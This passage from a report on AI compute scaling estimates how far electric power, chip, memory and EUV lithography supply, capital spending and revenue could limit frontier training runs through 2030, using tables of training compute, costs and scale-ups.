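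Patel also sees a lot of spare capacity in the existing grid. Utilities build enough for the hottest days of the year, and much of it sits idle the rest of the time. He argues that data centers could use another 20% of the grid if batteries or backup plants covered the few hours of peak demand, though he concedes that the necessary regulation would be difficult. His interviewer put that 20% at 200 GW, which is probably too high. It is a fifth of roughly a terawatt of installed capacity, which includes solar and wind plants that can't run on demand. American power stations produced only 477 GW on average in 2023, and a fifth of that is about 95 GW. Even that is many times what the largest training run would need.

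Patel considers labor the most serious obstacle. About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW site in Abilene at the peak of construction. At that ratio, adding 100 GW would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects wages to rise steeply and companies to have large sections of data centers assembled in Asian factories to reduce the work done on site.

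The two positions are closer than they seem, partly because CSIS is concerned with how long a project has to wait for power, while Patel is concerned with how much power the country can add by 2030. Epoch AI found that power was likely to be the first limit reached, but largely because it made a cautious assumption about supply. It considered power more flexible than chip production, since many more companies supply power and the United States had once added 250 GW of gas plants in ten years.

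Evidence since then favors Patel on the total amount. He says that the United States is adding about 20 GW of data center capacity in 2026 alone, which is two-thirds of what Epoch AI's central calculation left for AI in 2030. This is his own firm's figure, but the rapid growth of the largest sites points the same way. Other parts of the power sector have also expanded quickly. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that peak solar output on the main Texas grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. (A training run also needs power at night, so this helps only in combination with batteries or other plants.)

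His argument is weaker on timing and on whether a single training run could get enough power. Orders for generators don't guarantee delivery, and much of the equipment has never powered data centers on this scale. Even with hundreds of gigawatts spread across the country, one company may not be able to get 10 GW at sites with fast enough links between them. Power is therefore more likely to delay the largest runs than to limit their size permanently.

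Doubling the power adds only 0.3 of a tenfold increase, so the number of remaining scale-ups varies less than the range in gigawatts suggests. The table applies the 2030 worked example's assumptions (four months, 35% of peak speed, chips four times as efficient as the H100, 8-bit arithmetic) to different amounts of power.

| Power for one run | Training compute (FLOP) | Scale-ups beyond Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
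| 1 GW, about the largest site of 2026 | 2e28 | 1.6 |
| 2.3 GW, the largest site under construction | 5e28 | 2.0 |
| 4 GW, low end of forecast demand | 8e28 | 2.2 |
| 10 GW, the trend for 2030 | 2e29 | 2.6 |
| 16 GW, high end of forecast demand | 3e29 | 2.8 |
| 45 GW, high end of the 2024 supply estimate | 9e29 | 3.3 |

If developers never got more than 4 GW for a single run, they would lose less than half a scale-up compared with the trend. With 45 GW, chips would become the limit instead.

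## Chips, memory and the machines that make them

More electricity raises the limit on training compute only if developers can also get more chips. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 combines inputs from several companies, and Epoch AI tracks three of these inputs: logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Making the wafers also requires lithography machines, which print the circuits, and a single Dutch company makes the most advanced ones.

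### How an AI chip is made

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon on which a factory, called a fab, makes many chips at once. The logic dies cut from it do the arithmetic. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced wafers, according to Epoch AI. Advanced wafers are those of the "3-nanometer" to "5-nanometer" generations. A smaller number means a newer process with finer circuits.

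TSMC builds the circuits in layers and uses light to print the pattern of each one. Patel says a 3-nanometer wafer goes through about 70 of these printing steps, about 20 of which need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. An EUV machine produces this light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser, then uses mirrors to direct it onto the wafer. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells these machines.

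High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed right next to the logic die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. A logic die can work only as fast as data reaches it. Patel calculates that one stack of the latest HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes per second. Ordinary memory along the same length of chip edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, 20 to 40 times less, so designers can't simply switch to it, even though it is cheaper.

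In the last main step, a packaging process called CoWoS, TSMC mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin, densely wired silicon layer. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. Building new capacity takes much longer.

Packaging has expanded faster than any other stage. Based on the ranges Epoch AI uses, TSMC's monthly packaging capacity rose from roughly 14,500 wafers at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projected 100,000 by the end of 2026.

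A new logic fab takes two to three years to build according to Patel, and three to five according to Bengio and colleagues. Patel puts a memory fab at about two years, but choosing a site and bringing production up to full volume add to that. SK Hynix broke ground on its first American plant in August 2026 and expects it to make Indiana a key source of HBM by 2030, as 东方财富网's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026) reports. The supply of EUV machines is even slower to expand, and Patel expects ASML's output to rise from about 70 machines a year in 2026 to a little over 100 by the end of the decade.

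The bottleneck moves because the stages expand at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory became the bottleneck as packaging capacity grew. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years, when new chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to the 3-nanometer process. Patel thinks EUV machines will be the limit by 2028 or 2029.

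### How many chips one run could have in 2030

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI started from the world's supply of advanced wafers and worked down to a single training run.

1. Fabs would produce 10 to 37 million leading-edge wafers in total by 2030, and about 20% of them would become AI chips for data centers.
2. Together, the resulting chips could perform 2e30 to 4e31 FLOP a year.
3. One developer would own 10% to 40% of them and use about 80% of its share for training.
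4. The run would last two to nine months.

Multiplying the middle values (on a logarithmic scale) gives 9e30 × 20% × 80% × 0.35 years, or about 5e29 FLOP. Epoch AI's median of 9e29 is somewhat higher and corresponds to 100 million H100-equivalents training one model. At 40% of their 8-bit peak speed, that many chips would need a little over four months to reach 9e29 FLOP. The published range is 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents.

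The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how fast chip production will grow. Epoch AI assumed that it would grow by 30% to 100% a year, based on forecasts from TSMC and AMD and on plans for packaging and memory. Over six years, the low rate multiplies production by 5 and the high rate by 64. The assumption has held up well so far. If each chip also gets 1.4 times faster every year, the total computing power of new chips should grow 1.8x to 2.8x a year, and the computing power sold has recently grown about 2.5x a year.

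The assumed 80% share for training is harder to defend. Epoch AI argued that developers should use similar amounts of compute to train models and to run them, and that if training compute grows fourfold each year, most of the capacity at any moment should go to training the next model. But inference reportedly takes 60% to 80% of compute, which leaves 20% to 40% for training and lowers the median to between 2e29 and 5e29 FLOP. A company could still clear most of its chips for one exceptional run, but it would have to turn away paying customers for months.

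*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain about 2 million chips if the number of chips in the largest machine keeps growing 1.6x a year. World production that year would be 7.4 million to 144 million chips, so the machine would use between 1% and 27% of a year's output. This suggests that a machine of that size is feasible, but it isn't an independent check, because the production figures use Epoch AI's growth rates.

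Bengio and colleagues give a higher figure, writing that chip production trends make it possible to train a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, ten times what the current growth rate requires. That would be 2e30 FLOP, or 3.6 scale-ups beyond Grok 4. They cite a single study for both this figure and the 10% to 40% share that one company might own, which suggests the study is Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's median is about 43,000 times GPT-4's compute, though its range extends to 300,000 times.

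The 100,000-fold estimate also predates the memory shortage. It appeared in nearly the same words in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January of that year, so the 2026 edition adds no new evidence on chips. It is safer to rely on the weaker conclusion in both editions, that if investment continues, chip production probably won't prevent growth at current rates through 2030.

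### Taking a larger share or making more

AI developers can get more chips from the same factories if they outbid other customers or if the factories produce more. Outbidding can increase their supply very quickly, but only until they are buying everything the factories make.

According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. They could still take a great deal of logic capacity from makers of phones and PCs, but packaging and HBM had almost no other customers.

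These shares are Epoch AI's estimates. To find how much the four companies used, it estimated their chip sales from financial filings and analyst reports, then combined these with die sizes, the share of dies that work and the memory in each chip. For world supply, it divided TSMC's revenue by wafer prices, which gives 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers. It took the size of the HBM market from Micron and packaging capacity from industry analysts.

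Each of these inputs could be off by a fair amount. Epoch AI also left out parts and unfinished chips held by Google and Amazon, which makes the shares slightly too low. Its later explorer puts the packaging share at 80% to 85% after TSMC expanded, logic at about 11%, and HBM at nearly all supply in the second half of 2025. The logic share is so far below the other two that errors of this size don't change the contrast.

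If AI chips went from using 12% of the world's advanced logic production to using all of it, AI chip production would rise eightfold, or 0.9 of a scale-up. One customer has dominated a process before, when Apple took about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometer production in 2023. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that possible training compute would rise about tenfold in the extreme case where TSMC used all its capacity at 5 nanometers and below for AI chips until 2030.

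TSMC considers more than price when it allocates wafers. Patel says it prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary processors, whose orders grow slowly and steadily, before makers of AI chips. Nvidia got most of the 3-nanometer supply partly by placing early orders that it couldn't cancel. When Google asked for more in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% extra for 2026.

Patel argues that phones and PCs have no more capacity to give up. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's 12%, which covers all wafers from 3 to 5 nanometers in 2025, because Patel is looking ahead to the 3-nanometer process that the newest chips need. His interviewer cites a forecast from Patel's firm that Nvidia alone will have about 70% of 3-nanometer capacity in 2027. Much of the room to take a larger share could therefore disappear within two years.

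One developer can also take a larger share of the AI chips, which Bengio and colleagues expect to sustain compute growth in the near term. If one company owned 40% of the world's AI computing capacity and used 80% of that for a single training run, the run would use 32% of the world's capacity, or 13 times the 2.5% that a frontier run used in 2025. Combined with the eightfold increase in logic, that is about a 100-fold increase, or two scale-ups, without any growth in the world's output of advanced wafers. Nobody is likely to reach this upper limit, because packaging and memory would also have to expand eightfold and the rest of the electronics industry would have to do without advanced chips.

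The four designers have already used up one such gain in memory. Part of the rise in their share of HBM in 2025 came from American export controls, which cut off Chinese buyers. Samsung had shipped about 7 million stacks to those buyers in December 2024 alone. Further increases in HBM must come from new memory fabs or from DRAM wafers that would otherwise go into phones and PCs.

### The memory shortage

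In March 2026, the chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix, said that the supply of memory wafers was more than 20% below demand and that adding wafers would take four to five years. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in August that he expected the shortage to last until the end of 2030. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the company repeated the warning in October. Customers have already signed long-term agreements for more than half of SK Hynix's 2027 and 2028 capacity.

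An earlier glut led to the shortage. Patel explains that memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. They started again only after prices had risen, so he expects no substantial new capacity until late 2027 or 2028. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) gives similar dates. SK Hynix plans to finish an HBM packaging plant in South Korea at the end of 2027, while Samsung's next large fab and Micron's new plant in Japan should start producing in 2028.

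Kwak's forecast deserves some caution, because SK Hynix sells memory and benefits when customers expect it to stay scarce. 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026) reports his argument that memory is no longer a standardized commodity and that even a downturn would be gradual. Investors are less confident, and by late October SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since the middle of the year, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow.

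Memory is clearly in short supply now. SK Hynix's operating profit in the third quarter was 80% of its revenue, and Epoch AI mentions reports that customers have offered to pay for its new production lines and even for the EUV machines. Fabs take so long to build that the shortage should last into 2028. A shortage in 2030 would require demand to keep outgrowing the supply from fabs that open in 2027 and 2028, and nobody can know yet whether it will.

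Memory output is still growing. By Micron's estimate, the HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, though higher prices account for some of this. But newer chips also use more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200, so doubling memory production doesn't double the number of chips. Memory accounted for 63% of spending on AI chip components by the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

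Memory makers can divert DRAM from consumer products to AI, but a wafer yields only a quarter to a third as much memory when they make HBM from it. Each additional gigabyte for AI therefore removes three or four from other products. Patel projects that smartphone sales will fall 27% in 2026, from 1.1 billion to about 800 million. The market research firm Gartner projected a drop of only 8.4%. If Gartner is closer to the truth, phones will free up much less memory for AI.

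The shortage probably matters less for the largest training run than for the industry as a whole. If it halved the number of AI chips produced by 2030, and the leading developer kept the same share, the largest run would lose 0.3 of a tenfold scale-up. A rich developer could recover some of that by outbidding its rivals.

### How far lithography could limit production

Patel, an industry analyst, bases his case for a limit later in the decade on a calculation that starts from one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The figures are estimates he gave in round numbers in an interview.

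- A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.
- The 3-nanometer wafers need 20 EUV exposures each, or 1.1 million. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
- One EUV machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to 590,000 exposures a year.
- 2 million ÷ 590,000 = 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 machines working for a year.
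- Chipmakers have 250 to 300 machines. If ASML delivers 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and gradually more until it reaches 100 in 2030, the total will be about 700.
- 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of new chips a year.

The arithmetic is right, so the result depends on the inputs. ASML's current output matches Patel's figure. The company sold 17 EUV systems in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 68 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

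ASML could build more machines in future than Patel assumes. He gives two reasons for slow growth. The machines are extraordinarily hard to build, because each has about 18 precisely layered mirrors and production depends on thousands of suppliers and on specialists who can't be trained quickly. ASML and its suppliers also didn't believe that demand would grow as much as AI companies said. The second reason has weakened since he spoke in March. IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that ASML now expects demand to exceed its planned supply in 2027 and 2028, and is looking for ways to go beyond the 30% capacity increase it had planned for 2028.

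If that 30% applies to EUV machines and starts from 80 made in 2027, ASML would make 104 in 2028, two years ahead of Patel's schedule. If output kept growing 30% a year after that, the total would reach about 840 machines by the end of 2030, enough for 240 gigawatts a year. The gain is modest because most of the machines in use in 2030 either exist already or will be made in the next two years.

Patel deliberately ignored improvements in the machines, which makes his figure too low. ASML is raising the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts and selling upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers. But accounting for installation time would lower the figure. Machines shipped in 2030 would contribute little that year, because ASML has to take each one apart, fly it to the customer and reassemble it over many months. With about 600 machines fully operating, the total would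 be closer to 170 gigawatts.

Patel acknowledges that AI won't get all the machine time. He mentions the 200 gigawatts mainly to show that OpenAI's reported goal of about 52 gigawatts a year would take only about a quarter of that total.

A shortage of fabs could also hold production below what the machines allow. At Patel's ratio, 200 gigawatts would take 12 million advanced logic wafers a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 3.2 to 3.5 million for 2025. Production would have to grow about 30% a year for five years. In 2024, Epoch AI projected growth of 5% to 20% a year. At 20%, there would be enough wafers in 2030 for about 140 gigawatts, even if all of them went to AI. Chipmakers have since accelerated construction, so that projection may be too low. Memory would need 34 million wafers a year, or almost a million a month from each of the three large producers. Patel thinks they may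 reach that level, but no memory would be left for phones and PCs.

If EUV machines run short, chipmakers could return to older processes, which can make 7-nanometer chips without EUV. Patel accepts that this might happen if computing became valuable enough. He expects a heavy loss of performance, because smaller circuits fit more computation on one chip and data moves far more slowly between chips than within them. His example is that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some models 20 times as fast as the older Hopper chips. This is weak support, because he says both use the same process generation, so the gain must come from better design and networking. Some of those improvements would also help chips made in older fabs. He thinks there is almost no chance of a simple replacement for EUV by 2030, and he doesn't expect China to make EUV machines in quantity by then.

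The table converts each case into training compute. It assumes, following Epoch AI, that one developer gets 20% of a year's new chips and uses 80% of them for one run. Chip efficiency and run length are the same as in the estimates for electric power. The combination of these assumptions is new to this report, and the second and fourth cases are only illustrations.

| Case for 2030 | New AI chips per year | Power of one run | Training compute (FLOP) | Scale-ups beyond Grok 4 |
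|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate, all machines used for AI | 200 GW | 32 GW | 6e29 | 3.1 |
| AI gets half of the machine time | 100 GW | 16 GW | 3e29 | 2.8 |
| ASML's output grows 30% a year from 2028 | 240 GW | 38 GW | 8e29 | 3.2 |
| Each machine works 50% faster | 300 GW | 48 GW | 1e30 | 3.3 |
| Advanced wafer output grows 20% a year | 140 GW | 22 GW | 4e29 | 2.9 |

All five results are above the headline estimate of 2.6 scale-ups, and a developer could also use chips bought in earlier years. But if it used only 30% of its chips for training, each result would fall by 0.4, and most would be close to 2.6.

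A run of 2e29 FLOP at 10 gigawatts would need one year's output from 35 of the world's approximately 700 EUV machines. Lithography is therefore very unlikely to prevent a run of that size by 2030. Ten times as much compute from equally efficient chips would take 350 machines, half of the total.

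## Capital: who can pay for the next tenfold increase

Even if factories can make enough chips for a much larger training run, someone has to buy them. If chip prices never changed, a tenfold increase in compute would cost ten times as much. Chips get cheaper while developers scale up, so the actual multiple is lower:

cost multiple per scale-up = 10 ÷ (yearly gain in operations per dollar)^(years per scale-up)

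When training compute grows 5x a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.43 years. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, it buys 1.62 times as many by the end of that period, so a run ten times as large costs 10 ÷ 1.62, or about 6.2 times as much. Two tenfold increases multiply the cost by about 38, and three by about 236.

### How fast chips get cheaper

The 1.4x figure comes from a 2023 estimate that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. Scharre (2024) used it to project training costs in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

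Epoch AI has since measured performance per dollar for each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold by the amount spent on them. The fitted trend is growth of 1.49x a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x, so 1.4x is plausible but slightly pessimistic. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives almost exactly 1.4x a year.

Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. A developer who scaled up tenfold between chip generations would have paid about nine times as much.

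Some companies also pay much less than the average for compute. Google's TPU v6e chip offers about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar, partly because Google pays manufacturing partners rather than Nvidia, which charges high margins. That advantage is worth about half a scale-up in cost. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would also double a developer's FLOP per dollar, but only once.

| Compute growth per year | Gain per dollar per year | One scale-up | Two | Three |
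|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 1.36x (low end) | 6.4 | 41 | 267 |
| 5x | 1.4x | 6.2 | 38 | 236 |
| 5x | 1.49x (current estimate) | 5.7 | 32 | 181 |
| 5x | 1.66x (high end) | 4.8 | 23 | 114 |
| 4x | 1.49x | 5.2 | 27 | 137 |
| 2.5x | 1.49x | 3.7 | 13 | 49 |

Slower growth makes each step cheaper, because chips have longer to improve before the next one.

Direct estimates of training costs give similar or lower multiples. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard shows costs rising 3.5x a year, which would make each tenfold increase in compute 6.0 times as expensive if compute grows 5x a year. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) found a rate equivalent to 2.8x a year. At that rate, each tenfold increase would be 5.6 times as expensive if compute grows 4x a year, and 4.4 times if it grows 5x.

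### The price of a run, a cluster and a company's computing

The cost of training can mean any of three amounts. The rental cost of a run covers using the chips for the duration of the run. The price of the cluster covers buying those chips outright. A company's annual compute budget covers everything it does with chips, including experiments, the final training run, and serving customers.

A run the size of Grok 4 shows how far apart they are.

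- 5e26 FLOP ÷ 4e14 FLOP/s (an H100 at 40% of its peak) = 350 million chip-hours.
- At $1.40 an hour, Patel's estimate of what it costs to run an H100, the rental cost is about $490 million.
- Finishing in 100 days takes 145,000 chips. At $28,000 each, Epoch AI's price for 2024, they cost about $4 billion, before servers, networks and buildings.

These are round assumptions, and xAI's real costs may differ. The rental cost agrees with Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. The chips cost about eight times as much as the run because they last for years, but the run needs them for only about three months.

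Epoch AI forecasts that in 2030 the largest cluster will cost about $200 billion and developing one model will cost "billions of dollars". The second figure looks low, because Epoch AI also expects training costs to grow 2x to 3x a year. Five years of that growth would turn $400 million into $13 billion at 2x and nearly $100 billion at 3x.

Anthropic's accounts give an idea of the third amount. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and nearly $10 billion more in the third quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A $490 million training run would be less than 3% of that nine-month total, so the same spending could cover a much larger run.

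The next table applies the 6.2x multiple to the Grok 4 example.

| Further scale-ups | Training compute (FLOP) | Rental cost of the run | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5e26 | $0.5 billion | $4 billion |
| 1 | 5e27 | $3 billion | $25 billion |
| 2 | 5e28 | $19 billion | $150 billion |
| 3 | 5e29 | $115 billion | $950 billion |

The same method gives a chip cost of about $460 billion for a run of 2e29 FLOP (2.6 tenfold increases beyond Grok 4), or $230 billion with 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's estimate of about $200 billion is close to the 8-bit figure.

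### What the largest companies can spend

AI developers rent much of their hardware from a few very large technology companies, so those companies' capital spending is the main source of money for clusters. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and after their first-quarter results they planned about $725 billion for 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the plans totaled between $720 billion and $740 billion by the end of October, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, not because it lacked money.

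| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$7.6 billion or −$33.5 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Any of the four companies could buy the $25 billion of chips for one more tenfold increase with less than a fifth of its planned 2026 capital spending. The chips for two successive increases would take about one company's entire capital spending for a year, and the chips for three would cost more than all four plan to spend in 2026. These budgets also have to cover land, buildings and power equipment, and Amazon's includes warehouses.

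The last column shows how much cash each company had left after its investments. Most of these figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over in the third quarter of 2025 and were $45.2 billion short a year later. The lower figure for Amazon's shortfall comes from Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*, and the two reports presumably define cash flow differently. Either way, three of the four companies now invest more than their businesses bring in, and further growth depends on lenders and shareholders.

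The big technology companies have so far found the money. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover. Amazon has told investors it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026, and SpaceX, which builds the Colossus data centers, plans to raise its spending from $88 billion to $278 billion. Shareholders are less enthusiastic about this spending. After the October results, the big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value, and Alphabet's shares fell 13%.

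The largest cluster has been able to grow faster than total capital spending because it started as a tiny share of that spending. If the trend continues, its price will rise about 3.6x a year. The four companies' spending rose about 1.8x in 2026 and would rise 1.6x in 2027 if Bank of America's upper figure is right and covers roughly the same companies. The $4 billion of chips in the Grok 4 example equals about 1% of their 2025 spending. At these rates, the largest cluster would take about 4% of their spending in 2027.

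After that, the outcome depends on whether total spending keeps rising. If it levels off at $1,163 billion, the cluster that the trend requires would take 16% of the total in 2028, 56% in 2029 and 200% in 2030. If spending keeps growing 1.6x a year, the shares would be 10%, 22% and 49%. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would delay reaching each of these shares by about six months. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to prevent the next scale-up or the one after it, but the third would need either several more years of rapid investment growth or one project that takes a very large share of total spending.

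### How much revenue further steps would need

Investors will keep lending only if customers eventually pay. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, gives the most detailed look at a frontier developer's income. Its half-year and quarterly figures are unaudited. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports another $16.8 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of $67 billion, and notes that growth had slowed.

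The filing also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). This loss is a poor measure of whether Anthropic can pay for compute. According to Hindustan Times, $72.4 billion of it is a non-cash charge reflecting the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. The operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, and Anthropic made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter.

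We estimate that a company needs annual revenue of about 12 times a large training run's rental cost to do one such run a year without outside money. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter was about 60% of its revenue. We assume that 30% of compute spending goes to training and research, and that the final training run takes 1/2.2 of that, the median ratio for past models. The final run then gets about 14% of compute spending, or 8% of revenue.

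| Further scale-ups | Rental cost of the run | Yearly revenue needed | Multiple of Anthropic's current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 billion | $37 billion | 0.5 |
| 2 | $19 billion | $230 billion | 3.4 |
| 3 | $115 billion | $1.4 trillion | 21 |

By this measure, Anthropic already earns enough for a run ten times the size of Grok 4. If its revenue tripled every year, the rate Epoch AI found for leading developers in 2025, it would earn enough for two tenfold increases in autumn 2027 and for three in spring 2029, slightly ahead of the compute trend. If its revenue only doubled each year, it would not earn enough for three until early 2031. A company that spent its whole training budget on one run would need less than half as much revenue but would have nothing left for experiments.

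Revenue of $1.4 trillion would be a little over 2% of what employers worldwide pay for labor. Whether one company can earn that much depends on how quickly the value of a model rises with its size. If customers pay for the hours of human work a model saves, a model that costs six times as much to train has to save about six times as many hours to bring the same return. More capable models could do this by taking on kinds of work that earlier ones couldn't do. Epoch AI cites an economic model in which a large enough training run can automate all work, and the best level of AI investment quickly rises above 10% of world output. This result supports spending more only if such a run would in fact automate all work.

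Developers can draw on cash reserves and share sales instead of waiting for revenue. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and its share sale could raise up to $100 billion more. Together, these sums would cover the chips for two further scale-ups. But the company has already committed to spending much more. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attaches "a $441 billion asterisk" to its finances, and Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two totals probably cover different obligations. The $800 billion is about 12 times Anthropic's current yearly revenue, so the company is relying on years of further growth to use the capacity it has ordered.

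### How earlier forecasts of the spending limit fared

Forecasters have predicted before that compute would become unaffordable. In 2018, Ryan Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on a training run and a government $200 billion. According to Scharre, Carey calculated that the trend at the time would reach the company limit in 2021 or 2022 and the government limit in 2023 or 2024.

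Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated what the largest training run would cost if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day. The run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, $13.25 billion, by May 2023. By October 2024, it would take the same share of today's US economy as the Apollo program did in a peak year. Even if chips' performance per dollar doubled every two years, the cost of a run would pass US gross domestic product in May 2027, only 11 months later than with constant prices.

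Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break, but wrong to expect progress to depend less on compute afterwards. The most expensive known run still costs far less than the Higgs search, because even a modest slowdown in growth greatly reduces the eventual cost. Doubling every 3.4 months at constant prices multiplies the cost by 11.5 a year, or about 200,000 over five years. At today's rate of 3.6x a year, the cost grows about 580-fold over five years. Their main estimate for chips was also too pessimistic, because they assumed that performance per dollar would double every four years, and it has recently doubled in less than two.

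Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast was much more accurate. She expected spending growth to slow and the largest run in 2025 to cost between $300 million and about $1 billion. The rental estimate for a run of Grok 4's size falls within that range.

Scharre started from a cost of $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022 and published two main projections. In the first, compute doubles every seven months and cost every 9.7 months. In the second, the doubling time for cost lengthens by 1.5 months each year, a rate he called arbitrary, and hardware stops improving around 2031.

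| Year | Compute, constant growth | Cost | Compute, slowing growth | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.3e26 | $280 million | 1.8e26 | $220 million |
| 2027 | 8.0e27 | $3.6 billion | 2.6e27 | $1.2 billion |
| 2030 | 2.8e29 | $50 billion | 1.9e28 | $4.3 billion |
| 2033 | 1.0e31 | $600 billion | 8.1e28 | $12 billion |

Interpolating between the published years gives about 7e26 FLOP for 2025 from the first projection and about 4.5e26 from the second, so Grok 4's 5e26 fits both fairly well. The projections can't yet be tested against later years, because both figures for 2026 are above the largest run known to Epoch AI, but undisclosed runs may have reached them.

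Of Scharre's assumptions, the one about how much companies could spend is the most out of date. He put the private limit at tens of billions of dollars a year, based on 2023 capital spending of $27 billion to $29 billion at Meta and slightly more than $50 billion at Amazon. Both companies now plan to spend four to five times as much. Nobody is known to have spent tens of billions on one training run, so the limit itself remains untested. Scharre also wrote that companies might spend more if AI brought in enough revenue. Raising the limit four- or fivefold pays for only 0.8 or 0.9 of another tenfold scale-up, because each scale-up costs about six times as much as the one before.

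## Training time, data and communication delays

More money buys more chips, but it can't extend a training run indefinitely, make its steps happen all at once, or increase the amount of text people have written. Run length mainly affects how fast compute can grow, while communication delays and data limit how large a single run can be.

### How long a run can usefully last

Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs for the largest language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x), based on 38 models. For notable AI models of all kinds, it estimates growth of 1.2x a year since 2010.

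Nothing physical prevents a five-year run. But a competitor who starts later can buy better chips and use better algorithms, and may finish first with a better model. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculated where the balance lies. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and useful computation per dollar grows at a continuous rate of g a year. A run that lasts L years has to use the chips and methods available L years before the deadline, so

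useful computation by the deadline ∝ L × e^(−gL)

A longer run raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is largest when L = 1/g.

The best length for a training run therefore depends on what improves while the developer waits. If only chips improved, at the 2022 rate of g = 0.28, the best length would be 3.6 years. Better algorithms shorten it to 1.2 years, and growing budgets to 6.5 months. Budgets matter less if a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a calculation for that case, which gives 10.2 months.

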